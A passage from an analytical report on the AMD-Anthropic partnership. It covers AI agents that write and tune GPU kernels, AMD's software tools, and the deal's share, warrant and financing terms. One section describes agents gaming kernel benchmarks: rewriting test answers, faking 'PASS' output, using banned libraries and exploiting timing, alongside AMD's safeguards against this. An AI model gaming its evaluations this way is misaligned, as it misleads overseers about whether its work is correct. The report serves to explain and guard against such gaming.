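Constantin argued that the collaboration may matter more than the hardware, because software has held AMD back for years. That depends on how much of the work reaches ROCm. If Claude only writes fast kernels for running Claude itself, Anthropic could keep them private, and other developers would have no new reason to choose AMD over Nvidia. On the August results call, Su said AMD was working with "OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and others" to optimize ROCm for their models, and that the improvements would benefit all of AMD's customers, according to GamesBeat. At least some of the work should become public, though Anthropic is only one of several labs involved.

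### What AMD has released since July

The day after the deal, AMD announced ROCm.AI, a set of tools for programming its GPUs with AI agents. One tool, AMD Skills, gives coding agents instructions written by AMD's engineers, so the agents don't have to rely on general knowledge that is mostly about Nvidia. Another, Hyperloom, is meant to speed up a whole inference system automatically. AMD's Vamsi Boppana said the company wanted to turn popular coding agents into "Rocm superusers", according to ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai*. In August, ROCm 10 extended Hyperloom to more AMD GPUs.

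These tools work with Cursor and OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. This makes sense for AMD, which also sells to OpenAI, but it means an improvement in ROCm isn't necessarily due to Claude.

AMD claimed that ROCm.AI makes inference 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 on the same hardware, and training 2.4 times as fast. It attributed this to "AI-driven optimization", but its footnotes list other changes. For the model GLM-5, AMD replaced the SGLang engine with its own, ATOM. For Kimi K2.5, it moved from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22. For DeepSeek-R1, it compared a software package from September 2025 with one from June 2026. Human programmers wrote many of the improvements in the newer versions, and AMD didn't separate their contribution from the agents'. The tests also date from 7 July, two weeks before the companies announced their collaboration, so they can't be evidence that the collaboration works.

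AMD has said less about its own use of Claude. Its chief technology officer wrote in *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026) that agents were working on software, firmware and parts of chip design. He didn't name the model. One agent had solved a complex chip-design problem in a day after engineers had spent weeks on it, but one success is weak evidence that AMD will reach its goal of making its engineers ten times as productive "over time".

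In August, Su reported that open-source contributions to ROCm had increased tenfold over the past year. The number of contributions is a poor measure of progress because agents can produce a lot of code that nobody wants. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers closed about a quarter of their proposed kernel changes for the MI455X without adopting them. Some of that is normal in a fast-moving project.

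In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that Claude "has regressed" and "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* dated the decline to changes Anthropic made in February. Later in April, Anthropic traced a drop in Claude Code's quality to its own engineering mistakes, so Laurenzo was at least partly right. The episode suggests that some AMD engineers already relied on Claude for difficult work before the deal. It also shows a risk of the third promise, since a bad update at Anthropic could slow engineering across AMD.

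### Anthropic's three-day result

Anthropic made the strongest claim so far in November, when it told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get prompt processing for one internal model running on MI355X GPUs. Downing reported that this work would normally take up to 12 months and that Mythos Preview wrote almost all of the kernels by itself. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) gave the usual time as half a year in its headline, and reported that the result reached a "usable" level of performance.

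Usable performance can be well short of what the hardware allows, and Anthropic would still have needed fast software for generating answers and moving data between servers. It was also trying to sell shares at the time. But even if the whole job took a month rather than three days, that would be a big change.

The time engineers need to adapt Claude to a chip matters because AMD plans a new GPU platform every year. If they need 12 months, they finish at about the time the chip's successor comes out, but if they need only one, Anthropic can use the chip for most of its useful life. Because the MI455X needs new kernels, Anthropic will have to repeat much of this work for the racks it ordered.

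### How an agent speeds up a kernel

AMD's *GEAK V3*, a post on the company's developer blog, explains the method in detail. GEAK is AMD's open-source agent for writing kernels, and Hyperloom uses it for that part of its work. It goes through these steps:

1. GEAK finds the kernel and the files connected to it. It also finds or writes a test that checks whether a new version gives the right output.
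2. It times the existing kernel and runs a profiler, a program that measures where the time goes. The profiler may find, for example, that the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory.
3. A language model plans several possible improvements. Separate agents try them out, each in its own copy of the code.
4. GEAK runs every new version, rejects those that fail the test and times the rest.
5. The best correct version becomes the starting point for the next round.

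GEAK fixes the test and the timing method before the agents start. It also keeps a record of failed attempts, so the agents don't keep trying the same idea.

One of AMD's examples is a kernel for the MI300X that multiplies 16-bit numbers by FP4 numbers. For each block of 16-bit numbers, the kernel needs a scale factor that makes them fit the FP4 range, which ends at 6. If the largest number in a block was 0.08, the original kernel calculated its base-2 logarithm, about −3.64, rounded it down to −4 and subtracted 2 to get −6. It then calculated 2⁶, or 64, and multiplied the whole block by it, which brought the largest number to 5.12, within the FP4 range.

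Logarithms and powers are slow to calculate, and the agent found a way to avoid them with a few simple operations on whole numbers. A computer already stores 0.08 as 1.28 × 2⁻⁴, with the exponent −4 stored as 123 because the format adds 127 to every exponent. The new kernel reads the 123 and subtracts 129, which gives −6 again. To make the number 64, it adds 6 to 127 and writes the result, 133, as the stored exponent of a new number.

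The agent also let the GPU's processing units add their partial results directly to the output, and it chose different settings for tables of different shapes. Together, the three changes cut the average time across 55 configurations from 0.268 to 0.137 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.95 times.

When partial results are added directly, the sum depends slightly on the order in which the units finish, because of rounding, and that order changes each time. The same input can therefore give outputs that differ in the last digits. The test has to allow for these differences, but if it allows too much, it will also miss real mistakes.

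### How much faster the kernels get

AMD tested GEAK on the MI355X with kernels in three programming languages. The table gives average speedups over the original kernels. For comparison, AMD also tested mini-swe, the general programming agent it built GEAK on.

| Language | Kernels | GEAK v3 | mini-swe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP | 16 | 3.02 times | 2.11 times |
| Triton | 17 | 2.22 times | 1.25 times |
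| FlyDSL | 12 | 1.06 times | – |

The HIP result is the least relevant to Claude, because many of the HIP kernels process 3D scans. On the four HIP tasks that required understanding a whole codebase, the speedup was only 1.14 times. The Triton kernels are mostly parts of language models, and GEAK did best on the hardest Triton tasks, where the speedup was 2.78 times.

FlyDSL is a newer AMD language, in which the company is writing important kernels for the MI455X. GEAK barely improved the FlyDSL kernels. AMD's engineers may already have tuned them so well that there was little left to gain, which would be reassuring. The models may also have seen too little FlyDSL code in training. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) is one effort to address the general shortage of AMD examples. It provides large datasets for training agents on AMD kernels, which would help AMD most if the second explanation is right.

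Results from one set of kernels don't always carry over to another. AMD reported an average speedup of 3.32 times for GEAK's second version on one benchmark. On four kernels that AMD later used to compare the second and third versions, the second version's speedup was only 1.03 times, and it made one kernel slower. The third version almost doubled the kernels' speed.

Agents have improved quickly from a low base. Much of the research uses KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark of 250 PyTorch workloads that tests whether models can write fast and correct kernels (*TritonRL*, 2025). In the first KernelBench experiments, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks. The first version of GEAK wrote working kernels for up to 55% of tasks in a different benchmark, TritonBench. More recent work covers conditions closer to real use. *KernelGenBench* (2026) compares models and agents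 across several hardware platforms, and *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) bases its tasks on recorded workloads.

A faster kernel speeds up a model only in proportion to how much of the running time it takes. If a kernel takes 30% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the whole job still takes 80% as long as before, which is a speedup of 25%. AMD's results for complete models are mostly in this range:

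- GEAK's work on one kernel gave AMD 8% to 10% more speed in its MLPerf submission for the model GPT-OSS 120B.
- Shan and colleagues found a gain of 21.8% in GEAK's records, from rewriting a matrix multiplication on the MI355X.
- On DeepSeek V4, a new attention kernel made the MI355X produce 2.1 times as many tokens.

The DeepSeek gain is impressive, but it also means the old attention kernel was very poor. A new kernel can save only the time that the old one took, so the old one must have taken more than half of the total time. Agents are good at finding such problems. They had less success with the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, where Shan and colleagues reported that GEAK's gains stopped at about 10%. Those multiplications matter a great deal to companies that serve the largest models.

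### Fast kernels that are wrong

An agent that gets credit for passing a test and running quickly may find ways to do both without improving the kernel. Shan and colleagues described several safeguards in AMD's code. GEAK can undo any changes that agents make to the test files, because an agent could otherwise rewrite the correct answers to match its own output. Another AMD tool looks for programs that simply print "PASS". AMD also bans certain libraries so that an agent can't use a ready-made kernel instead of writing one. Shan and colleagues concluded that it is harder to trust a kernel's benchmark results than to generate the kernel.

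Agents can also cheat on timing. A program starts a kernel and continues without waiting for the GPU to finish, so a timer that stops when the program moves on misses most of the work and makes a slow kernel look extremely fast. AMD's own tools have also produced wrong results without any cheating. GEAK at one point timed the original kernel and recorded the result as the agent's.

Honest mistakes are harder to catch, because a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. One of AMD's showcase results may contain such a mistake. GEAK achieved a 14-fold speedup on a kernel that sorts laser-scanner points into small cells, mainly by sharing the work among many threads instead of leaving it to one. In the code AMD printed, the old kernel stops counting points when a cell is full, while the new one stops storing points but keeps counting them. Unless another part of the program corrects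 the count, a later step could read past the end of the cell's list of points. A test in which no cell fills up wouldn't catch this.

Similar faults have already reached AMD's users. The bug that made a model on the MI355X write fluent but wrong answers occurred because a kernel failed to clear one piece of memory before using it, and it appeared only when the system was serving few requests at once. If agents write hundreds of kernels, engineers will need much more thorough tests to find the few that fail like this. *AsmEvo* (2026), which uses agents to tune AMD kernels at the level of individual machine instructions, adds a check that the new code is functionally equivalent to the old. Where it works, this check gives a stronger guarantee than a test on sample inputs.

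### Translating code from CUDA

Agents can also adapt existing CUDA kernels. This is easier than starting from nothing, because the agent can compare the new kernel's output with the original's. Much of the translation is mechanical. For example, `cudaMalloc`, the CUDA function that reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc` in AMD's HIP.

The difficulties come from differences between the chips. For example, the MI355X runs threads in groups of 64, so a translated kernel still written for Nvidia's groups of 32 may compile without an error but leave out half the numbers in a sum.

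The MI455X should make this easier. Like Nvidia's GPUs, it uses groups of 32, and Shan and colleagues describe its unit for moving blocks of data as almost identical to Nvidia's. An agent could therefore keep more of a kernel's original design. Anthropic already has fast kernels for Nvidia's GPUs that an agent could translate.

### Whether agents can close the gap

The best independent evidence in AMD's favor comes from SemiAnalysis, whose staff use Claude Code and Codex to get new models running on release day. An agent downloads the instructions for a model, sets up the test and monitors it on the GPUs. If the test fails, the agent looks for the fault in the inference engine and often fixes it with some guidance. Shan and colleagues wrote that a team of "2.5 engineers" couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier. One fix the team contributed to vLLM let AMD GPUs use a faster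 way of generating text with the model MiniMax M3.

Agents help AMD because it has fewer software engineers than Nvidia. Its software is also mostly open source, so an agent can trace a fault through several layers and fix the one that caused it. Anush Elangovan, who runs AMD's AI software, is relying on this. According to LinearB, his team uses agents to rewrite ROCm, and AI models have learned more about it because its code is public.

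But every agent needs GPUs to test its code, and AMD is short of them. Shan and colleagues reported that AMD was adding 2,000 GPUs for its developers in July and another 6,000 later in the year, or about 1,000 servers in total. An agent working on disaggregated serving needs at least two servers, so at most about 500 could run at once. If each engineer directs 25 agents, that is enough for 20 engineers. Agents can take turns, and work on a single kernel needs much less hardware, but the shortage is worst for multi-server software, where AMD is furthest behind.

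The published results also mostly cover work within one server. AMD's introductory post, *Hyperloom*, says the tool will cut the time to optimize an inference system from weeks to hours but gives no measured example. The first version supported the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X, but not the MI455X.

Agents will therefore probably help Anthropic sooner than they help AMD's other customers. Anthropic has to support only its own models, those models are strong, and it has plenty of reasons to spend computing time on the problem. A smaller company that relies on public software has to wait for AMD to find the faults, fix them and test the fixes.

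### Nvidia and others have agents too

AMD won't be the only chipmaker to benefit. One of the fixes SemiAnalysis made with its agents was for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine. AMD took the lead over Nvidia on MiniMax M3 within days of the model's release, but AMD itself wrote that "NVIDIA caught up fast".

AMD could still narrow the gap if both companies had equal tools, because software can't make a chip faster than its hardware allows. Suppose two GPUs have the same peak speed, but Nvidia's software reaches 60% of it and AMD's reaches 30%. If agents bring both to 80%, Nvidia's GPU becomes a third faster and AMD's becomes 2.7 times as fast. This is a reasonable expectation for an older model that both companies have had time to optimize.

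New models are harder for AMD, because the company that first writes good kernels for them has an advantage until the other catches up. Nvidia has more than ten times as many GPUs for internal development, so it can run more agents, and the models behind these agents were probably trained on far more CUDA than ROCm code. Nvidia could still be first each time, but agents may shorten AMD's delay from months to days, and a delay of a few days wouldn't matter much to most buyers.

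Makers of other chips may be a greater threat to AMD. *D2K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning experts' designs into efficient kernels, cites agents that write kernels for Intel's GPUs and for specialized AI accelerators. AMD's GPUs have more in common with Nvidia's than Amazon's and Google's chips do, so moving CUDA code to them has usually been easier. AMD would lose part of that advantage if agents made it easy to move code to the other chips. Anthropic already uses Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips and could shift more of its work to whichever is cheapest, so better agents would also put pressure on AMD's prices.

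## AMD's investment in Anthropic

On 20 November 2026, AMD paid $2.5 billion for 30.1 million non-voting shares in Anthropic, about 0.23% of the company. This was half of the $5 billion maximum it pledged in July. Under AMD's earlier deals with OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, each customer can earn up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. At AMD's share price on 11 November, each of those packages was worth up to $82 billion, more than 16 times the most AMD has promised to invest in Anthropic.

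### From pledge to purchase

When AMD made its pledge, Anthropic was a private company valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round. Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October. On 10 November, it named seven technology companies that would buy another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to selected investors instead of the public. The companies would pay the IPO price, and each was responsible only for its own purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

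AMD had committed a fixed dollar amount, so the IPO price determined how many shares it received. Anthropic initially expected to price the shares at $70 to $78 each, but on 18 November it set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares on sale (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, AMD's $2.5 billion bought about 30.1 million shares, compared with 33.8 million at $74, the middle of the original range.

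The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and both sales closed the next day. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the placement, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). AMD provided about 2% of the total.

Anthropic's closing announcement lists AMD among the buyers but doesn't give its amount. That figure comes from the final prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, went through buyer by buyer:

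| Buyer | Amount | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | $1.0 billion each | 12,048,192 each |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 |

These add up to 313,253,007 shares, exactly the total that Anthropic announced.

The prospectus also connects the purchase to the July deal. Cape Fear Advisors reported that the $2.5 billion counts towards the share purchases of up to $5.0 billion that AMD promised when it agreed to supply the hardware. Before the prospectus, outsiders had to infer the connection because AMD hadn't named the recipient in its 10-Q. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships. Both sides had named only four of them, which did not include AMD's.

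AMD paid the same price as the public, so the price did not obviously favor either company. Anthropic did save about $17 million in fees on AMD's part of the placement, because it paid its banks nothing on the placement, compared with about 56 cents per share on the public offering.

### What AMD owns

AMD holds Class N shares, while the public bought Class A. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the two classes have identical rights except for voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote, and a Class N share has none except where the law requires it. Anthropic describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners".

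AMD has no vote, but even ordinary shares would have given it almost no influence over which chips Anthropic buys. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

It doesn't make the shares much harder to sell either, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Buyers get ordinary voting shares, so they have no reason to demand a lower price.

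AMD signed no lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after an IPO, but it still has to wait before it can sell freely. Anthropic didn't register the placement shares with the US securities regulator, which makes them "restricted securities". An outside investor can normally sell such shares on the public market after six months, which for AMD would be about 20 May 2027. A typical lock-up lasts about as long. AMD could sell earlier in a private deal, or if Anthropic registered the shares.

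AMD's percentage stake depends on which shares are counted. After the banks used their option to buy extra shares, Anthropic had about 13.37 billion shares outstanding. AMD owns 0.225% of that total, which values Anthropic at $1.11 trillion at the IPO price. For accounting purposes, Anthropic excludes 847 million shares held by its subsidiary, the Public Benefit Fund, and without them AMD's stake is 0.24%. If Anthropic issues all the shares it may owe to employees, Amazon and others, AMD's stake will fall to about 0.17%. Google and Amazon each own 13% to 15%.

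AMD breaks even on its Anthropic shares at $83 each and gains or loses $30 million for every dollar the price moves above or below that. If the shares rose by 20% to $99.60, AMD would have a paper gain of $500 million, and if they fell by 20% to $66.40, it would have a paper loss of the same size. AMD's net income in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.3 billion, so a gain or loss of that size would be noticeable but not dangerous.

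These gains and losses will probably affect AMD's profit every quarter, even if it never sells a share. Companies generally have to value shares at their market price when one is readily available, and count any change as income or expense. Gains on AMD's long-term investments, several of which had recently gone public, contributed $549 million in the first half of 2026, or 13% of its pre-tax income, according to its 10-Q. The Anthropic shares nearly double that portfolio, which was worth about $2.9 billion in June. They will first affect the results for the quarter that ends on 26 December.

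### The other $2.5 billion

AMD may have to invest up to $2.5 billion more, and expects to finish investing by the end of its financial year in December 2028. Neither company has published the conditions for the remaining investment, and AMD may never pay it if those conditions aren't met.

The deployment milestones that BTW Media reported are hard to reconcile with the first half of the investment, which AMD paid before the main deployment began. Anthropic already had its first Helios racks running, so AMD may have tied the payment to a very early milestone. But the published conditions of the placement included completion of the IPO and approval by Anthropic's stockholders, neither of which depended on deployment.

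Milestones are more plausible for the second half. Google made a similar agreement in April, committing $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Milestones would also fit the deadline. If Anthropic finishes installing its first AMD gigawatt between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028, AMD could make a payment tied to that gigawatt before the end of its 2028 financial year.

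The price of the remaining shares is also unknown. If AMD pays the market price at the time, it can't gain or lose on them until it buys. If the July agreement fixed a price or a formula, AMD could pay less or more than the market price. At $83 per share, the second half would bring AMD's total to about 60 million shares, or 0.45% of Anthropic.

### How the OpenAI and Meta warrants work

AMD offered its two biggest GPU customers its own shares instead of money. It issued OpenAI's warrant in October 2025 and Meta's in February 2026. The customers earn the shares in batches, known as tranches:

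1. The customer buys AMD's GPUs. In its announcement of the Meta deal, AMD (2026) said that Meta's first tranche vests with the first gigawatt of shipments, and the others as Meta's purchases grow towards 6 gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price has to reach a target. In Meta's case the targets rise to $600, according to the securities filing in which AMD (2026) set out the terms.
3. The customer has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use a tranche that has vested.
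4. The customer pays one cent per share, and AMD issues the new shares.

OpenAI has until October 2030 to exercise its warrant, and Meta has until February 2031. As of 27 June 2026, neither had earned any shares.

In the same filing, AMD wrote that Meta had agreed to "a binding commitment" to purchase GPUs. One would expect a weaker commitment from the $222 million of long-term contracted revenue that AMD reported in June. That figure may exclude some of the commitment, for example because AMD doesn't count orders until Meta fixes the products and quantities, or because the individual orders last a year or less. Meta's commitment makes it somewhat more likely that Anthropic's agreement contains a minimum purchase, although AMD has announced none.

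The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What AMD provides | Up to $5.0 billion in cash | Up to 160 million new AMD shares to each |
| What AMD gets for it | Anthropic shares | One cent per share, and a customer with a reason to keep buying GPUs |
| Trigger | The IPO and other conditions for the first half, unpublished conditions for the rest | GPU purchases, AMD's share price and other conditions |
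| Effect on AMD's accounts | Cash becomes an investment that can gain or lose value | Lower revenue, plus a liability that grows when AMD's shares rise |
| Effect on AMD's shareholders | They indirectly own a little of Anthropic | They own a smaller part of AMD |

The accounting is less favorable for the warrants. Under US rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally treats their grant-date value as a discount and subtracts it from revenue as the customer buys. AMD also classifies the warrants as liabilities for now, so it has to revalue them as its share price changes. For instance, if the liability covered 27 million shares, a $10 rise in the share price would increase it by about $270 million.

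As a result, a rise in AMD's share price reduces its reported profit. The warrants didn't affect AMD's accounts in the first half of 2026, but a $1.1 billion change in the value of these liabilities reduced its net income in the third quarter, when it began shipping the MI455X in volume. Buying Anthropic's shares doesn't reduce revenue in this way, because AMD got shares of equal value for its money.

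### What the warrants are worth

AMD's shares opened at $515.21 on 11 November, according to EconoTimes. At that price, 160 million shares are worth $82.4 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. Every $10 change in AMD's share price changes their value by $1.6 billion.

This is the most the warrant could be worth at that price, since OpenAI will get all the shares only if it buys all the GPUs and meets every other condition. A fair estimate today would be lower. But even a sixth of the shares would be worth $13.7 billion, far more than $5 billion.

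If OpenAI earns its shares evenly over the 6 gigawatts, it gets 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth $13.7 billion at the November price. AMD's revenue from selling a gigawatt of hardware is probably $10 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI could therefore get back most of what it pays, or even more, in AMD shares.

AMD probably did not intend to be this generous. AMD's *Form 10-K* gives a closing share price of $143.81 on 27 June 2025, a little over three months before the OpenAI deal. At that price, the shares for one gigawatt were worth $3.8 billion, which looks like a large discount but not a giveaway. The warrant has become so valuable because AMD's share price has more than tripled since then.

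AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost of the warrants through dilution. AMD had 1.63 billion shares in July 2026. If one customer earned its full 160 million shares, it would own 8.9% of the enlarged company. If both did, they would together own 16.4%. At a share price of $515, one full warrant costs existing shareholders about $46 per share. If AMD invested the full $5 billion in Anthropic and lost all of it, the cost would be about $3 per share.

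Whether the warrants were a bad bargain depends on how much they raised AMD's share price. Meta can earn all the shares in its warrant only if AMD's share price reaches $600, which would value the company at almost $1 trillion, compared with about $235 billion in June 2025. If winning OpenAI and Meta as customers convinced investors that AMD could compete with Nvidia, AMD's shareholders gave up a sixth of the company for a gain several times as large. If the share price would have risen anyway, for instance because of AMD's fast-growing sales of server CPUs, they overpaid. Both probably contributed to the rise, and nobody can separate their effects with any confidence.

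The price targets protect AMD's shareholders from the worst outcome, because if AMD's shares do badly, the customers miss the later tranches and AMD gives up fewer shares. With Anthropic, AMD has spent $2.5 billion and could lose all of it if the investment fails, but it can't lose more than it invests.

### Why Anthropic got cash instead of warrants

Neither company has explained why Anthropic's terms ran the other way, so all of the following reasons are inferences.

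The rise in AMD's share price from $150 to $500 is probably the most important reason it did not offer Anthropic a warrant like OpenAI's. At the rate it gave OpenAI, AMD would have owed Anthropic about 53 million shares for 2 gigawatts. Those shares would be worth $27.5 billion at the November price, while the whole order will probably bring in $20 billion to $40 billion.

AMD also needed a big customer less than it had in October 2025, when OpenAI became its first multi-gigawatt customer. That deal helped persuade others that AMD's GPUs were a serious choice. By July 2026, Meta and Microsoft had signed up as well. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it hardly needed another reason to buy GPUs, which strengthened AMD's negotiating position.

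AMD couldn't have offered OpenAI a similar amount in cash. It had $10.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, while 160 million of its shares were worth $23 billion even at the June 2025 price. AMD could afford to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic over more than two years.

The terms also match Anthropic's earlier deals with other suppliers. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion, according to Fortune. Anthropic may have asked AMD for the same arrangement. It was also preparing to go public, and selling shares for cash is easier to explain to new investors than holding a warrant whose value depends on a supplier's share price.

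On the known terms, AMD gave up much less to win Anthropic's order than it did to win the other two. This doesn't show that Anthropic got a worse deal than OpenAI, because AMD hasn't published what any of the three customers pays for the GPUs. Anthropic may have negotiated a lower price in place of a warrant.

### The lease guarantee

In July, AMD was also negotiating to guarantee Anthropic's future data center leases, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz. The Journal attributed this to one person familiar with the matter. Such a guarantee would require no money from AMD at first.

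A guarantee like this, also called a backstop, makes it easier to build a data center for a young company. The developer borrows billions of dollars and repays the loan from the rent, so its lenders want to be sure the tenant can pay for about 15 years. AMD would promise to pay the rent if Anthropic didn't. The lenders could then rely on AMD's finances as well as Anthropic's, which should make the loan cheaper or available sooner. AMD would benefit because developers need financing to build the data centers that will house its GPUs.

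As of 27 June, AMD had already guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data center rent for other companies, unnamed "commercial partners" with leases of up to 15 years. It sometimes receives warrants from a partner in return. The maximum AMD could owe falls as the partner pays its rent. AMD records only the estimated value of the guarantee in its accounts, which was too small to be material in June.

The guarantees for Anthropic could be much larger. A landlord that spent $12 billion on a one-gigawatt building and wanted a 10% annual return over a 15-year lease would have to charge about $1.6 billion a year. That comes to $24 billion in total, almost six times AMD's total guarantees in June. If Anthropic stopped paying after five years, AMD would be responsible for the remaining $16 billion.

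AMD would probably lose much less than that, since somebody else could rent the building. If the landlord took two years to find a new tenant at the same rent, AMD would have to pay about $3 billion. If the new tenant paid only half that rent, the cost would rise to more than $9 billion. AMD could also limit its risk by guaranteeing only part of the rent or only the first few years.

The worst feature of the guarantee is that Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI collapses, when AMD would also be selling fewer GPUs and holding Anthropic shares that had lost much of their value. Empty data centers would be hard to fill at that point. Because AMD's losses would all come at once, the guarantee is riskier than its size alone suggests.

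AMD and Anthropic probably hadn't signed a rent guarantee by early August. In the notes to its second-quarter accounts, AMD disclosed the investment commitment and $9.5 billion of new data center leases it had signed after the end of June, but no new guarantee. It is unclear whether the companies agreed on one later. Anthropic needs one less since its IPO, which raised over $100 billion, but a landlord may still want a second company to guarantee the rent on a 15-year lease.

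AMD's own new leases could serve the same purpose if any of the space is for Anthropic. AMD would then owe the rent from the start instead of only after a default.

### AMD's bond sale

In August, three weeks after the Anthropic announcement, AMD borrowed $4.75 billion in its largest ever sale of dollar bonds. AMD said the money was for general corporate purposes, possibly including repaying debt. Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*, noted that the amount was close to the up to $5 billion AMD had agreed to invest in Anthropic, but reported that AMD had not connected the two.

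AMD sold four groups of bonds that fall due in three to ten years. Strong demand let AMD pay 0.9 percentage points more interest than the US government on the ten-year bonds, about a quarter of a point less than it had first indicated. Investors evidently weren't worried about AMD's promises to Anthropic.

AMD had other uses for the money. It had to repay $875 million of bonds in September, which left about $3.9 billion. It also had $17.4 billion of purchase commitments due in the second half of 2026, more than the $13.1 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

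AMD had started to increase its borrowing capacity before the deal. In May it replaced a $3 billion bank credit line with a $5 billion one and raised the limit on its short-term borrowing from investors from $3 billion to $5.5 billion. It had used neither by the end of June. This suggests that AMD was preparing to need more cash generally as it began producing Helios racks, and that it would probably have sold bonds in 2026 even without the Anthropic deal.

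The investment still added to that need. AMD's business generated $5.3 billion in cash in the first half of the year, so the $2.5 billion it paid in November equaled almost three months of cash generation at that rate. If AMD pays around 5% interest on its new debt, borrowing $2.5 billion costs it about $125 million a year. Anthropic's shares would have to rise about 5% a year to cover the interest, unless AMD counts the profit on the GPUs as part of its return.

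## Whether the money goes in a circle

AMD's deal with Anthropic is circular in the sense that AMD is investing in a company that will buy its products. There is much less support for the usual accusation that such money creates sales that wouldn't otherwise exist. AMD's $5 billion is at most a quarter of what it will probably earn from the order, and Anthropic could have paid for the racks without it. But if spending on AI collapsed, AMD would lose sales at the same time as its Anthropic shares fell.

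### What counts as circular

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes circular financing in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* as chipmakers and large cloud companies taking stakes in AI developers or neoclouds, "who in turn commit to multi-year purchases of chips or computing power". The AMD deal roughly fits this definition, although it's unclear how firmly Anthropic has committed to buy.

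Critics usually make a stronger claim, that the seller's money returns to it as sales and makes demand look larger than it is. That is true only if the buyer also bought more than it would have without the money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup with no customers, and the startup spends it all on the chipmaker's GPUs. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the startup had $100 billion from its own customers and would have bought the GPUs anyway, the chipmaker's accounts would look the same, but the sales would reflect real demand.

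Several ordinary business arrangements resemble this:

| Arrangement | What the seller provides | Effect on the seller's reported sales |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor financing | A loan, investment or guarantee that helps a customer buy | The full price counts, and losses appear later if the customer fails |
| Strategic stake | Cash for shares, whatever the customer buys | None |
| Volume discount | A lower price for a larger order | Sales fall by the amount of the discount |
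| Circular financing, as critics use the term | Money without which the customer would buy less | Sales include some of the seller's own money |

AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta work much like a volume discount. AMD calls its investment in Anthropic a "strategic equity investment", but Reuters reported in July that it depended on deployment milestones. The final prospectus supports this, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones.

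AMD paid $2.5 billion in November, which covers the first of those milestones in advance, so it will owe more only when Anthropic passes milestones worth over $2.5 billion in total. Because the investment grows with deliveries, it is best described as vendor financing in the form of shares.

### Critics and defenders

The full case against the deal has four steps:

1. AMD gives money to Anthropic, which buys AMD's GPUs.
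2. Anthropic would buy fewer GPUs without the money.
3. AMD's sales therefore overstate the demand for its products.
4. If AI spending falls, AMD loses both sales and the value of its shares.

Press coverage of the deal has mostly not followed the money beyond AMD's investment in its own customer. Stanciuc wrote that the deal fits a pattern in which "suppliers fund the customers who buy from them", but added that AMD's underlying business "is not imaginary". Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI 'circularity' concerns* (2025) made a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic deal.

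*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second step. An investor that sells computers benefits when a startup spends more on them, whereas an ordinary venture investor wants the startup to spend as little on them as possible. The paper is about Amazon and Google, which each own more than a tenth of Anthropic. AMD has the same incentive but owns about 0.23% and has no vote, so it can do little to make Anthropic spend more.

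On the fourth step, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that disappointing demand would tighten the loop by forcing companies that depend on investors' confidence to cut capacity just as competition intensified.

The people defending circular investment in DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) were talking about the whole industry. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, said the relationships "make strategic sense" and did not see them as financial engineering. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments thought the biggest suppliers' strong finances reduced the near-term risk. Tan's point is a good argument that Nvidia or Google would survive a bad investment, but it has no bearing on whether their sales are inflated.

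In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, the investor David Cahn called such deals vendor financing, in which chip companies subsidize customers and effectively lower prices. He thought they did this because lenders refused to bet on demand for data centers 15 years ahead, so somebody else had to take that risk.

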